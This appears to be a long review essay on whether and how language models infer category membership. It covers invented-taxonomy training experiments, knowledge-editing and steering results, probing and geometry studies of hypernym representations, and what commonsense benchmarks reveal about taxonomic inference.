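| Creatures compared with ruper | How many | Properties shared with ruper |
|---|---|---|
| Closest relative, bisder | 1 | 6 |
| Others in the same half of the tree | 2 | 4 |
| The other half of the tree | 4 | 2 |

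The training text never names a category. A model can discover that ruper and bisder belong together only from what they have in common.

Bisder also has a property of its own, P ("chubbles bragely"), and each of the six more distant creatures has a control property, C₁ to C₆. The model never sees any of these seven with ruper. Recall that the induction advantage is the log-probability of P after ruper's name minus the average for the controls. The researchers compute this difference for several sentence templates and average the results. Here is an example with made-up numbers and two templates:

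| Template | log p(P) | log p of the six controls | Average control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is known that ruper ..." | −4.0 | −5.0, −5.5, −6.0, −6.0, −6.5, −7.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| "In the past, ruper ..." | −4.5 | −4.5, −5.0, −5.5, −5.5, −6.0, −6.5 | −5.5 | 1.0 |

The induction advantage is the average of the two differences, which is 1.5. With natural logarithms, P is therefore about 4.5 times as probable after ruper's name as a typical control (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). The actual test used 12 templates, 10 of which did not appear in training. All the properties in a comparison start with the same verb, so the model only has to choose between adverbs with the same number of tokens.

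Sobotka and colleagues found a clear advantage that disappeared when they removed the shared properties, so the shared properties must have caused it. This doesn't quite show that the models use categories, because in this taxonomy being close in the tree and having many properties in common are the same thing. The experiment therefore can't separate category membership from similarity the way Rodriguez and colleagues tried to.

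### Why larger models generalised less

Models generalised better when they had been trained on more general text before the sentences about the creatures were introduced, but larger models generalised worse. The smallest Pythia model had one of the highest induction advantages, and OLMo 2 1B did better than OLMo 2 7B, although all sizes were trained on the same creature sentences.

Sobotka and colleagues think this is a tradeoff between memorising and generalising. A small model can't quickly store every pair of creature and property, so it represents creatures through what they share, while a large model can store the pairs. In line with this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller advantage early in training.

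A less worrying interpretation is that the larger models fit the training text more closely. The text contains thousands of statements that bisder chubbles bragely, and none that ruper does. A model that fitted it perfectly would treat P like the controls, since none of them ever follows ruper's name, and its induction advantage would be zero. On this interpretation, the larger models have learned from the absence of any such statement about ruper. That is reasonable after so many repetitions about bisder, but it would be a mistake with a fact that appears in the text only once.

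The comparison held the amount of data fixed, but developers usually train larger models on more data. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size wasn't the only difference. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a bigger model will generalise more from a few new facts, but it doesn't show that today's largest models are worse at induction.

### What so small a taxonomy can't show

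The taxonomy has only eight creatures in a perfectly balanced tree, while real biological categories overlap, differ greatly in size, and have exceptions like the penguin. Each version of the taxonomy also has only one creature like ruper to test, and most results average over three versions. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier taxonomy to weaken the effect but not reverse it, which is plausible but untested.

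The facts also appeared far more often than most facts do in real text. When the researchers inserted them less often, the models failed to memorise even the sentences they had seen, so they had nothing to generalise from. When the researchers stopped inserting the sentences halfway through the run, the models lost both the facts and the induction within a few hundred steps.

In a further experiment, the models first learned one grouping of the creatures and then a conflicting one. They gradually lost the old grouping, but learned the new one less well than models that had never been trained on the old one. Changing the grouping through the prompt was much easier, since a few examples were enough to make a model extend properties according to the new grouping instead of the one it had learned in training.

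### Moving a Siamese cat to the dogs

A more drastic test moves a familiar thing to a different category. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) contains 976 such edits, written by hand, across 41 categories that include animals, plants, foods and vehicles. One edit makes the Siamese a kind of dog. If the edit works properly, the model should also change its answer about the sound a Siamese makes from "meow" to "bark", although the edit doesn't mention sounds.

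They edited Llama 2 7B in three ways. Fine-tuning trained it on the new fact, and ROME, an editing method from 2022, made a small targeted change to its weights. The third way left the weights alone and started the prompt with "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog". These are the percentages of right answers to multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25%:

| | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
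|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new category itself | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay the same | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

Fine-tuning shows most clearly that a model can learn that something belongs to a category without learning what follows from it. After fine-tuning, the model nearly always answered that a Siamese is a dog, but its answers about the properties that should change were no better than guesses. With ROME or the prompt, the model did better but still got more than half of those properties wrong. Edits to rarer things worked slightly better, perhaps because the model had less to unlearn.

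The gap between the models and people is probably smaller than it looks. Powell and colleagues told the 19 participants that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, and gave them the example of a parrot that is a fish and therefore has scales. The models got no such explanation. Llama 2 7B also lacked some of the property information, since even without an edit it correctly answered only 78% of the questions about properties that the old and new categories share.

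The answer key may also be wrong, because moving a species to another group doesn't change the animal. Whales, for example, had the same bodies after people stopped calling them fish. Someone who learned that the Siamese is really a dog might sensibly conclude that some dogs meow. The instruction to imagine the change makes the intended answer fairly clear, but an edit to a model's weights contains no such instruction.

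The reversal curse reappeared on reversed questions, such as which animal is a type of dog. Fine-tuning got 5% of the new categories right, and ROME got 10%. Prompting got 100%, but Powell and colleagues suspect that the model simply repeated "Siamese" because it was already in the prompt. These figures are all for a small model from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well editing works on current models.

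### Does ordinary training spread a fact to its consequences?

ROME and the reasoning model both need special methods to infer a category's properties. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, looked for the same step in ordinary pre-training. They tested, for example, whether training a model on text saying that a boat has a hull makes it more likely to predict that a canoe has one.

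Researchers trained BERT from scratch for a million steps. Every 50,000 steps, they copied the model, inserted premises such as "a boat has a hull" into one batch of text, and updated the copy once. Then they checked, for 711 inferences from Leap-of-Thought, whether the conclusion had become more probable, compared with a control property from a neighbouring category. The effect did not grow over the course of training, as it should have if BERT had been learning to infer. By the end, the premise raised the probability of the right property no more than that of the control.

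Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT learns this kind of knowledge from which words occur together. That fits the robin experiments, but they acknowledge that a single update is a very weak intervention. Sobotka and colleagues' models were trained on their facts in thousands of batches. The same BERT scored 89% on Leap-of-Thought after fine-tuning, so it could learn to make the inference when trained directly to do so.

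### Subset relations between made-up words

Fine-tuning a model on an inference can teach it to make that inference even if it couldn't before. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, avoided this by adding new words to the model's vocabulary and training only the vectors that represent those words. The rest of the model stayed unchanged, so any understanding of subsets must come from the original model.

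The training consisted of yes-or-no questions about chains of sets, v₁ ⊂ v₂ ⊂ v₃ and so on, where ⊂ means "is a proper subset of". The tests covered transitivity (v₁ ⊂ v₃) and asymmetry (v₂ is not a subset of v₁). The minimal training set contained just enough facts to derive the answers, and a fuller one added examples of the rules not being tested. For comparison, the researchers also put the facts in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers as Llama 3 8B / Mistral 7B.

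| | Minimal training | Fuller training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, two links | 59 / 57 | 66 / 57 | 50 / 50 |
| Transitivity, four links | 42 / 41 | 68 / 62 | 50 / 49 |
| Asymmetry, neighbouring sets | 7 / 14 (all distances) | 65 / 73 | 58 / 79 (all distances) |
| Asymmetry, sets four links apart | | 94 / 99 | |

After minimal training, both models usually accepted that v₂ is a subset of v₁ as well as the reverse. Nearly all the right answers in training had been "yes", so the models probably kept answering "yes". With the fuller data they did much better on asymmetry, but on transitivity they scored only modestly above chance (50%).

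Having the facts in the prompt didn't help with transitivity at all, which seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues. But both models are small and had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, so the result is better evidence about what small models can do in a single step than about in-context learning in general.

Shaki and colleagues also tested equality. After minimal training, Llama got 75% of the symmetry questions right and Mistral 65%, and the researchers infer that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is". This inference isn't convincing, because their questions contain both names and need only a "yes" or "no", whereas Berglund and colleagues' models had to produce the missing name. Recognising a reversed fact is easier than recalling it. The 2026 experiments with hidden words also suggest that the cause is the direction of training.

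### From words to pictures

Researchers can also withhold a category from one part of a system and see whether another part supplies it. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected an image model trained without text to a language model trained without images. They trained only the small network between the two, using questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" about pictures of 1,216 kinds of things. In the strictest version, they removed every question about the 53 wider categories, such as birds, and afterwards asked whether new pictures contained a bird.

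The system did better than chance with the language model's learned weights but little better than chance with random ones, so the link from crow to bird must have come from the language model's training on text.

It might have applied a simple rule, that whatever is a crow is a bird. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained the system on the wrong pictures:

| Picture that goes with "crow" | Pictures that go with other bird names | Recognising "birds" |
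|---|---|---|
| A crow | The right birds | Above chance |
| A penguin | Other birds, mixed up | Almost the same |
| A kayak | Hummus, bandages and other unrelated things | At chance |

A system that followed the rule would have called the kayak a bird, because it had learned to call the kayak a crow. The tested system did so no more often than chance. But the pictures don't have to show birds. In a smaller experiment, the researchers exchanged whole groups, so that bird names went with school supplies, for example, and the scores were still above chance and not significantly lower than with the right pictures.

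Visual similarity within a category seems to be what matters. Wider categories also scored better when their pictures were more similar, whereas how well the language model knew the category in text made no measurable difference. Similarity may matter because the connecting network turns similar pictures into similar inputs for the language model. Pictures of crows, cardinals and parrots would then end up close to the word "bird", while pictures of kayaks and hummus would be too far apart. If so, the system relies more on similarity than on a rule about crows, as the models in Rodriguez and colleagues' study partly did. The main experiments used language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, but one with 8 billion also failed to apply the rule to unrelated pictures.

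## How category structure is represented inside models

The kayak experiment suggested that the system recognised birds partly because pictures of them produce similar inputs, but the evidence came only from the system's answers. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes for each token at each layer.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
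|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to tell from the activations whether, say, "bird" is a hypernym of "robin" | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Geometry | Measures distances and angles between vectors | How the vectors are arranged | Why they have this arrangement, and whether it affects any answer |
| Intervention | Changes or removes some activations and checks the answer | These activations affect the answer | What else they do, and whether other parts do the same job |

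Negative results are harder to interpret. A probe may fail because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple to extract it, and an intervention may fail because another part of the model takes over. All three methods, except for the simplest geometric analyses, require access to a model's internals, so researchers mostly use small models with public weights. Nobody appears to have published such a study of category inference in the frontier models of 2026.

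### Individuals and categories in word vectors

Older systems gave each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words around it, so that words used in similar contexts got similar vectors. Gupta and colleagues examined such vectors for 4,750 named individuals, such as Marie Curie and Mumbai, and the 577 categories they belong to. The vectors were trained on 100 billion words of news.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On average, an individual had a cosine similarity of 0.22 with other members of its category and 0.16 with the word for the category. Marie Curie would therefore typically be closer to Einstein than to "scientist". The members of a category formed a region of their own, and the category word usually lay outside it.

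To see whether membership could still be recovered, they trained classifiers on pairs of vectors. These are the F1 scores with different kinds of wrong pair, where accepting every pair would score 0.67:

| Wrong pairs in the test | Example | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | city, Mumbai | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two individuals | Mumbai, Vicksburg | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Any wrong category | Mumbai, statesman | 0.55 | 0.85 |
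| A similar wrong category | Mumbai, residential area | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Telling individuals from categories was easy, but matching an individual with the right category was hard. The linear classifier had no chance at the harder task. It received the two vectors side by side and gave each its own score:

score(w, v) = a · w + b · v

The simpler classifier adds separate scores for the two words. If it rates "Mumbai, city" above "Mumbai, statesman", it must also rate "George Washington, city" above "George Washington, statesman", because the difference depends only on the second word. Its poor performance therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack information about categories. The neural network, which can combine the two vectors, found some of that information.

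Gupta and colleagues then replaced the vector for the category word with the average of the category's known members. On categories with at least five members, this raised the network's score for similar wrong categories from 0.71 to 0.79. But comparing Marie Curie with the average scientist measures how much she resembles other scientists, which is closer to typicality than to membership. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that names and common nouns appear in different kinds of sentences, which could explain part of the original gap.

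Some of the classifier's mistakes show how much it relied on association. It correctly classified the Cheshire Cat as a fictional character but also as a writer, presumably because the cat appears in news articles about literature. Other apparent mistakes were correct, such as classifying the playwright Richard Brinsley Sheridan as a politician. He was one, although WordNet doesn't list him as such.

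### How answers leak into a probe's training data

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a probe on BERT's word vectors, which vary with context, to judge whether one word was a hypernym of another. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe was right more than 90% of the time when only the hypernym was new to it, but less than 60% when both words were new. Guessing would give about 50%.

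The probe's high score probably reflects what it learned about particular words. If it has learned that "robin" goes with "bird", it may also classify a robin as an animal because the vectors for "animal" and "bird" are similar. That similarity doesn't help with a pair such as "trout" and "fish" if both words are new to the probe. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that high probing accuracy doesn't show that BERT has systematic knowledge of hypernyms.

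Gupta and colleagues had the same problem with word vectors. When they let words from the test pairs appear in training, a slightly larger network's score on similar wrong categories rose from 0.69 to 0.83.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested chains of three categories, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. Their probe had no trainable parameters. It classified each pair of categories by copying the label of the most similar pair in a set of labelled examples. They checked whether a probe that classified a humanoid as an automaton and an automaton as an artifact also classified a humanoid as an artifact.

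Over 666 chains, the probe recognised the link from the first category to the last 66.2% of the time, and the rate rose to 82.4% when it had recognised both direct links. Lin and Ng emphasise the remaining 17.6%, where the answers contradict each other. I think it is equally important that the rise doesn't require transitivity. The pair humanoid–artifact shares its first vector with one recognised pair and its second with the other, so a probe that relies on similarity between pairs is likely to accept it too.

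The correct examples also always had the narrower category first, while the wrong pairs had no fixed order. A probe could therefore do better than chance just by detecting whether the second word was more general. The labelled examples included complete chains, so the probe had already been trained on indirect links.

Cao and colleagues designed their own test to block several such leaks:

- Shared words: no word in a test pair appears in training, in the singular or the plural.
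- Indirect links: the training data includes robin–bird and bird–animal but never robin–animal.
- Reversed pairs: if robin–bird is in the data as a hypernym pair, bird–robin is not there as a hyponym pair.
- Shared sentences: the two words always come from different sentences, because a model may already have combined information about words it read together.

### Six relations between words

Cao and colleagues used a probe that can match one word with another. For each relation r, it learns a table of numbers W and computes a score from the vectors e of the two words:

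score_r(w, v) = e_wᵀ W_r e_v = Σᵢⱼ (e_w)ᵢ (W_r)ᵢⱼ (e_v)ⱼ

The probe multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, weights each product by an entry in W, and adds up the results to get a score. It is called bilinear because the score is linear in each vector separately. The probe then converts the scores for all the relations into probabilities.

The order of the words can matter. Suppose "robin" is (2, 1), "bird" is (1, 2), and W has a 1 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. The score is then the first number of the first word times the second number of the second word:

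- robin, bird: 2 × 2 = 4
- bird, robin: 1 × 1 = 1

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, which predicts the next word; ModernBERT, which fills in missing words; and LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that fills in many missing words over several rounds. They also trained probes on random vectors and subtracted their scores, so that a probe got no credit for learning which relations were common. The table shows the results for Llama, which did best overall. The first score is F1, and the second counts a pair only if the probe identifies the relation correctly in both orders.

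| Relation of the second word to the first | Example | Recognising the relation | Both orders right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | robin, bird | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hyponym | bird, robin | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Whole | leg, body | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Part | body, leg | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonym | coach, bus | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonym | day, night | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The asymmetric relations in the first four rows scored higher than the symmetric ones, but still only moderately well. ModernBERT and LLaDA showed the same pattern, with mostly lower scores.

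To test transitivity, the researchers trained the probes only on direct links, then tested them on pairs two to nine links apart. Llama averaged 0.15 for hypernyms and 0.12 for hyponyms. Its scores stayed above 0.10 up to six links but fell below zero at nine, meaning the probe did worse there than one trained on random vectors. LLaDA and the older word vectors averaged below zero for both relations.

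A word and its distant categories appear in very different contexts, which may explain the decline. Cao and colleagues give the example of "gym", whose direct hypernym is "building". Sentences about gyms and sentences about buildings both mention things inside them, but a sentence about objects in general may have nothing in common with either. In line with this, ModernBERT and LLaDA depended more on context for direct hypernyms but more on the word itself for indirect ones. Llama depended more on the word itself for both.

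Cao and colleagues see their results as possible evidence against the theory that a word's meaning can be learned purely from the contexts it appears in. That is a rather strong conclusion, since Llama can presumably classify a coach as a kind of bus, and the low score for synonyms may only mean that this information isn't in a form their probe can extract. They acknowledge that a nonlinear probe might find more, and that a probe's score doesn't show how well the model would do on a task.

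### Do categories sit at right angles?

A probe learns which features of the vectors to use. Park and colleagues (2025) instead derived how categories should be arranged, then checked for that arrangement. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains the idea with birds and fish. Moving a vector from "fish" towards "bird" should change which kind of animal it represents, but not whether it represents an animal. This works if the direction from "fish" to "bird" is at right angles (orthogonal) to the vector for "animal".

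Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, which means that multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results gives zero. Park and colleagues' claim for birds is therefore

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

Here is a small example with three numbers per vector:

| Category | Vector | Dot product with "animal" | Dot product with "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
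| Bird | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| Fish | (2, −1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| Robin | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 5 |

"Bird" minus "animal" is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with "animal" is zero. Each narrower category keeps the whole vector of the wider one and adds a component in a new direction, so dot products can test membership. Every vector in the table has a dot product of 4 with "animal", but only "bird" and "robin" have a dot product of 5 with "bird".

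Park and colleagues found roughly this arrangement for WordNet categories in a model's unembedding vectors, which the model uses at its last step to score each possible next token. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern across layers. The vectors for a category and its hypernym had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, and the difference between them was almost exactly orthogonal to the hypernym's vector. For two siblings, such as dogs and cats, these difference vectors tended to point away from each other, with a similarity of about −0.30.

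Part of this pattern could arise even if models don't treat categories specially. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. And if the vector for "mammal" is close to the average of the vectors for individual mammals, the differences between those vectors and the "mammal" vector must roughly cancel out, so they will tend to point away from each other. If there were four mammals, all equally far from their exact average, the average cosine similarity between their differences would be −0.33.

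Nava and Wyart offer a more complete explanation, based on how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, they use a measure that is approximately

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. A positive value means that the words appear together more often than chance would predict. On average, M fell roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words in WordNet.

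They illustrate this with a small tree, in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Their fitted curve for M at a distance of d links is 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). This gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for bird and fish (two links), and 0.014 for bird and flower (four links). For just the four lowest categories, one can work out by hand which contrasts dominate:

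| Flower, tree, bird, fish | What the pattern separates | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | Nothing | 1.967 + 0.166 + 0.014 + 0.014 = 2.161 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | Plants from animals | 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105 |
| +1, −1, 0, 0 | Flowers from trees | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801 |
| 0, 0, +1, −1 | Birds from fish | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801 |

These patterns are the eigenvectors of the table of M values, and their strengths are its eigenvalues. Word vectors built from the table vary most along the strongest patterns, so they separate plants from animals before birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broad categories separate before narrow ones in any balanced tree of this kind, as long as M is positive and falls with distance. They found the predicted patterns in simple word vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B.

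The tree-like arrangement can therefore come from counts of word pairs alone. Sobotka and colleagues, who recovered the tree of their invented creatures by clustering, also found structure that no sentence in the training text had stated. Models may still use the arrangement. But membership was hard to recover from Gupta and colleagues' word vectors, which also came from word contexts, so a tree-like geometry isn't enough for reliable category inference.

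### Reading a category and changing it

Researchers have to change such directions to find out whether a model uses them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) does this with directions derived from the middle layers. It includes individuals whose names take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, whereas Park and colleagues' method covers only single tokens in the last step.

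They first learned a linear map from the activations for an individual or category to the later activations for its parent, such as from Babe Ruth to "baseball player". Running the map backwards gave them a direction for each parent. They then used these directions in two ways:

- Reading: they checked which parent's direction best matched the activations for a new individual or category.
- Steering: at every layer, they subtracted the direction for the true parent and added the direction for another, then checked whether the model now gave the other parent a higher probability.

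They tested only branches of the tree that they had not used to learn the map, and only facts that the models had answered correctly. These are the success rates in percent for people and for living things:

| Model | People: reading | People: steering | Living things: reading | Living things: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92 | 69 | 90 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 64 | 75 | 53 |
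| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 46 | 81 | 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 85 | 25 | 80 | 12 |

Two controls make the positive results convincing. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the correct parents in the test, reading accuracy dropped to between 0.7% and 1.8%. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B in random directions of the same size, it worked 0.14% of the time, compared with 56% for the real directions, averaged over all five subjects.

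Qwen3 14B's activations contained the right parent category for 80% of the living things, but changing the corresponding direction rarely changed the model's answer. The model may use other directions, or several parts of it may supply the same answer. A study that only trained a probe would have missed this difference between Qwen3 14B and the small Llama.

The directions also depended on the subject. A map learned from one subject, such as people, often still worked fairly well for reading parent categories in another, but much less well for steering the model's answers. So no single "is a kind of" direction seems to control the answers in every subject.

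Sakata and colleagues then tested whether changing a parent also changes the categories above it. The results varied by model and across all five subjects. One of the subjects was places, where the relation is "part of" rather than membership, but the logic is similar. In one successful case, they changed only the parent country of the city of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco. The model then also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia.

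For edits that should change a place's country, region and continent, Llama 3.1 8B changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the model inferred the continent from the country, the continent shouldn't change when the country stays the same. The edit may instead move a city towards Africa in general, which often changes the continent but not the country. Sakata and colleagues also caution that their results don't show a change passing step by step through the hierarchy.

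### Following an inference through the network

The steering experiments concern stored categories, whereas Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied inference from categories given in the prompt. They used Llama 2 7B and the invented taxonomies of PrOntoQA. In a typical problem, the prompt states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must determine whether Max is bright. The model writes out a chain of thought, which the researchers divided into ten steps. In some steps the model chooses what to write about, in some it copies a fact, and in others it infers a new one, such as that Max is a tumpus.

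One study focused on the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B, the components that move information from one token to another. To test which heads mattered, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads with an average taken from other problems, which removes the information specific to the current problem. Depending on the step, they could disable between 475 and 663 heads and still keep at least 88% of the model's correct answers.

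The heads that the researchers had identified as important for inferring also worked for choosing and copying, although the researchers had expected separate heads for each step. This overlap is plausible because inferring that Max is a tumpus also involves choosing the right fact and copying a word from it.

In the first half of the network's 32 layers, attention heads moved information between related names, such as from "lempus" to "tumpus". From about layer 16, heads began to follow the facts in the prompt more closely and to write the answer. Several heads wrote the same answer in parallel, drawing on the question, the chain of thought so far, or the solved examples at the start of the prompt. Drawing on the solved examples can lead to errors, since the same invented word can have a different role in an example.

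For the steps that infer a new fact, some of these heads took the answer from the chain of thought the model had already written, so the written steps contributed to the answer but were not the only route to it. The knockouts are direct evidence that a group of heads matters. The evidence for separate routes is weaker, because the researchers mostly reconstructed them from where heads attended and what they output, without disabling one route at a time.

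Dutta and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether two invented names were related, unrelated or negatively related, as in "wumpuses are not red". A linear probe failed, but a four-layer network succeeded, most clearly on layers 10 to 15 of the language model. They conclude that the information moves between names nonlinearly. But their linear probe received the two vectors side by side, like the linear classifier in Gupta and colleagues' study, so it couldn't detect whether the names matched. A bilinear probe would have been a fairer test.

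Llama 2 7B is an old and small model, and every problem had the same form. The analysis also left out the layers between the attention heads, where researchers think models store many of their facts. This omission matters little when the taxonomy is invented, but those layers would probably matter for a question about Luna, where the model has to recall that cats are mammals.

### Sparse features for animals

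A single number in a model's activations often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B that became active together, and called each group a component.

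Switching off the component for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer "Abuja" to a question about China's capital. Changing the country this way succeeded in 96% of cases, and changing both the country and the kind of fact succeeded in 90%.

In a test on the class, order and family of 26 animals, the component for a species' class was generally contained in the component for its order, which was contained in the one for its family. For example, the question about the angelfish's order activated the features from the question about its class, plus some others.

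Deng and colleagues then compared the family components of different species. They measured how different two sets of features, A and B, are by their Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (features in both A and B ÷ features in A or B)

If two species have 30 features each and share 20 of them, they have 40 distinct features between them, so the distance is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Grouping the closest species step by step produced a tree that was very accurate for classes but had notable mistakes for orders and families.

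The researchers put these results in an appendix because Gemma 2 2B couldn't reliably answer the questions about animals, which also made steering with the components work poorly. This was sensible, because without successful steering, the nested components show only which features are active together, and the nesting has simpler explanations. A question about an animal's family may activate more features because it is more specific or more difficult. The tree could also reflect general similarity between animals, which Rodriguez and colleagues found hard to separate from category membership in their interventions. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a model that identifies families reliably and test whether switching off the features for a class also changes the answers about the orders and families within it.

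## What commonsense reasoning benchmarks say about category inference

Developers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key, and rarely look at activations. Several well-known benchmarks are meant to measure common sense, which Davis and Marcus say includes taxonomic reasoning. But a high score mostly doesn't show that a model can infer that Luna is a mammal, because two of the main benchmarks were deliberately designed to leave out much of this inference.

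### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that always picks the first noun is right half the time.

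*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the design rules for the schemas, one of which excludes sentences like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. Ruling out "pills" as the meaning of "they" is a very simple category inference, because it relies on knowing what kind of thing a pill is. The rule therefore removes sentences that category knowledge alone would settle. Some schemas still need a little of this knowledge. In one, Alice tries to stop her daughter from barking at a party, and the reader has to know that people don't normally bark to work out who is behaving strangely.

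Six programs entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. By November 2019, a fine-tuned language model scored 90.1% on the standard 273 sentences, where people score around 95%. Word association can solve 37 of those sentences. For example, a program can work out that "repaired" refers to a roof and not a fallen tree because people often repair roofs but not fallen trees. A program that solved only those 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so they can't explain the 90.1% score. Other researchers attributed part of that score to lenient scoring, subtler cues and test material in the training data, and scores fell significantly when they corrected for these. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy to score but not an adequate test of common sense.

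### CommonsenseQA and the missing "is a" links

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, built their 12,247 questions from ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts that Leap-of-Thought later used too:

1. They took a concept, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".
2. A paid volunteer wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of the three as its answer.
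3. The same person added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one invented.
4. Two other people tried each question, and it stayed in if at least one of them got it right.

One of the resulting questions is where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain.

Talmor and colleagues removed ConceptNet's "is a" links before creating the CommonsenseQA questions because researchers had already studied that relation extensively. Almost half of the questions (47.3%) come from links about where things are. Some questions still require category knowledge because people wrote them freely. In a random sample of 100, Talmor and colleagues found 17 that required knowing that something belongs to a larger class. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to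 26%.

A model that can't do category inference at all would have to guess on those 17 questions, and with five options it would get about 3 of them right. If it answered everything else correctly, it would score 86% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 89% that people scored.

ConceptNet can also be used to test the "is a" relation, which CommonsenseQA leaves out. Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Relations*, gave GPT-4o mini pairs such as "car" and "vehicle" and asked which relation connects them. The prompt illustrated each relation with examples instead of naming it. When the model could choose from all the relations, it wrongly chose "is a" more often than the right answer for 13 of them. On a test made up only of true "is a" pairs, this habit would have produced correct answers. The confusion largely disappeared when the model had only five relations to choose from.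 GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so the result may not apply to current models.

### HellaSwag and PIQA

In HellaSwag, a model picks the best continuation of a short text. The texts and right endings come from video descriptions and WikiHow articles. The wrong endings come from the first GPT model, and a filter kept the ones that language models of the time scored as most plausible. People were expected to get about 95% right and the models of 2019 less than 50%. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example in which a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one wrong ending, she uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy.

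The reader has to know what hoses and baths are for. Knowing that a dog is an animal hardly matters, since the text already describes the dog running around.

PIQA tests reasoning about physical tasks. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) describes it as 21,000 questions inspired by the do-it-yourself website Instructables, each with a goal and two possible solutions. Categories may matter more here, because people can often infer what an unfamiliar tool does from the kind of tool it is. Nobody appears to have counted how many PIQA or HellaSwag items need such an inference, so scores on these benchmarks can't show whether a model fails at it.

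### One question about a mountain beaver

A few benchmark items depend on category membership. *Exploring and Analyzing Machine Commonsense Benchmarks* (Santos, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from CycIC, a benchmark derived from Cyc. A couple out for a walk saw either a Point Arena mountain beaver or a ring, and it was not a mammal. The question is whether it was a ring, and answering it by inference requires knowing that a Point Arena mountain beaver is a mammal.

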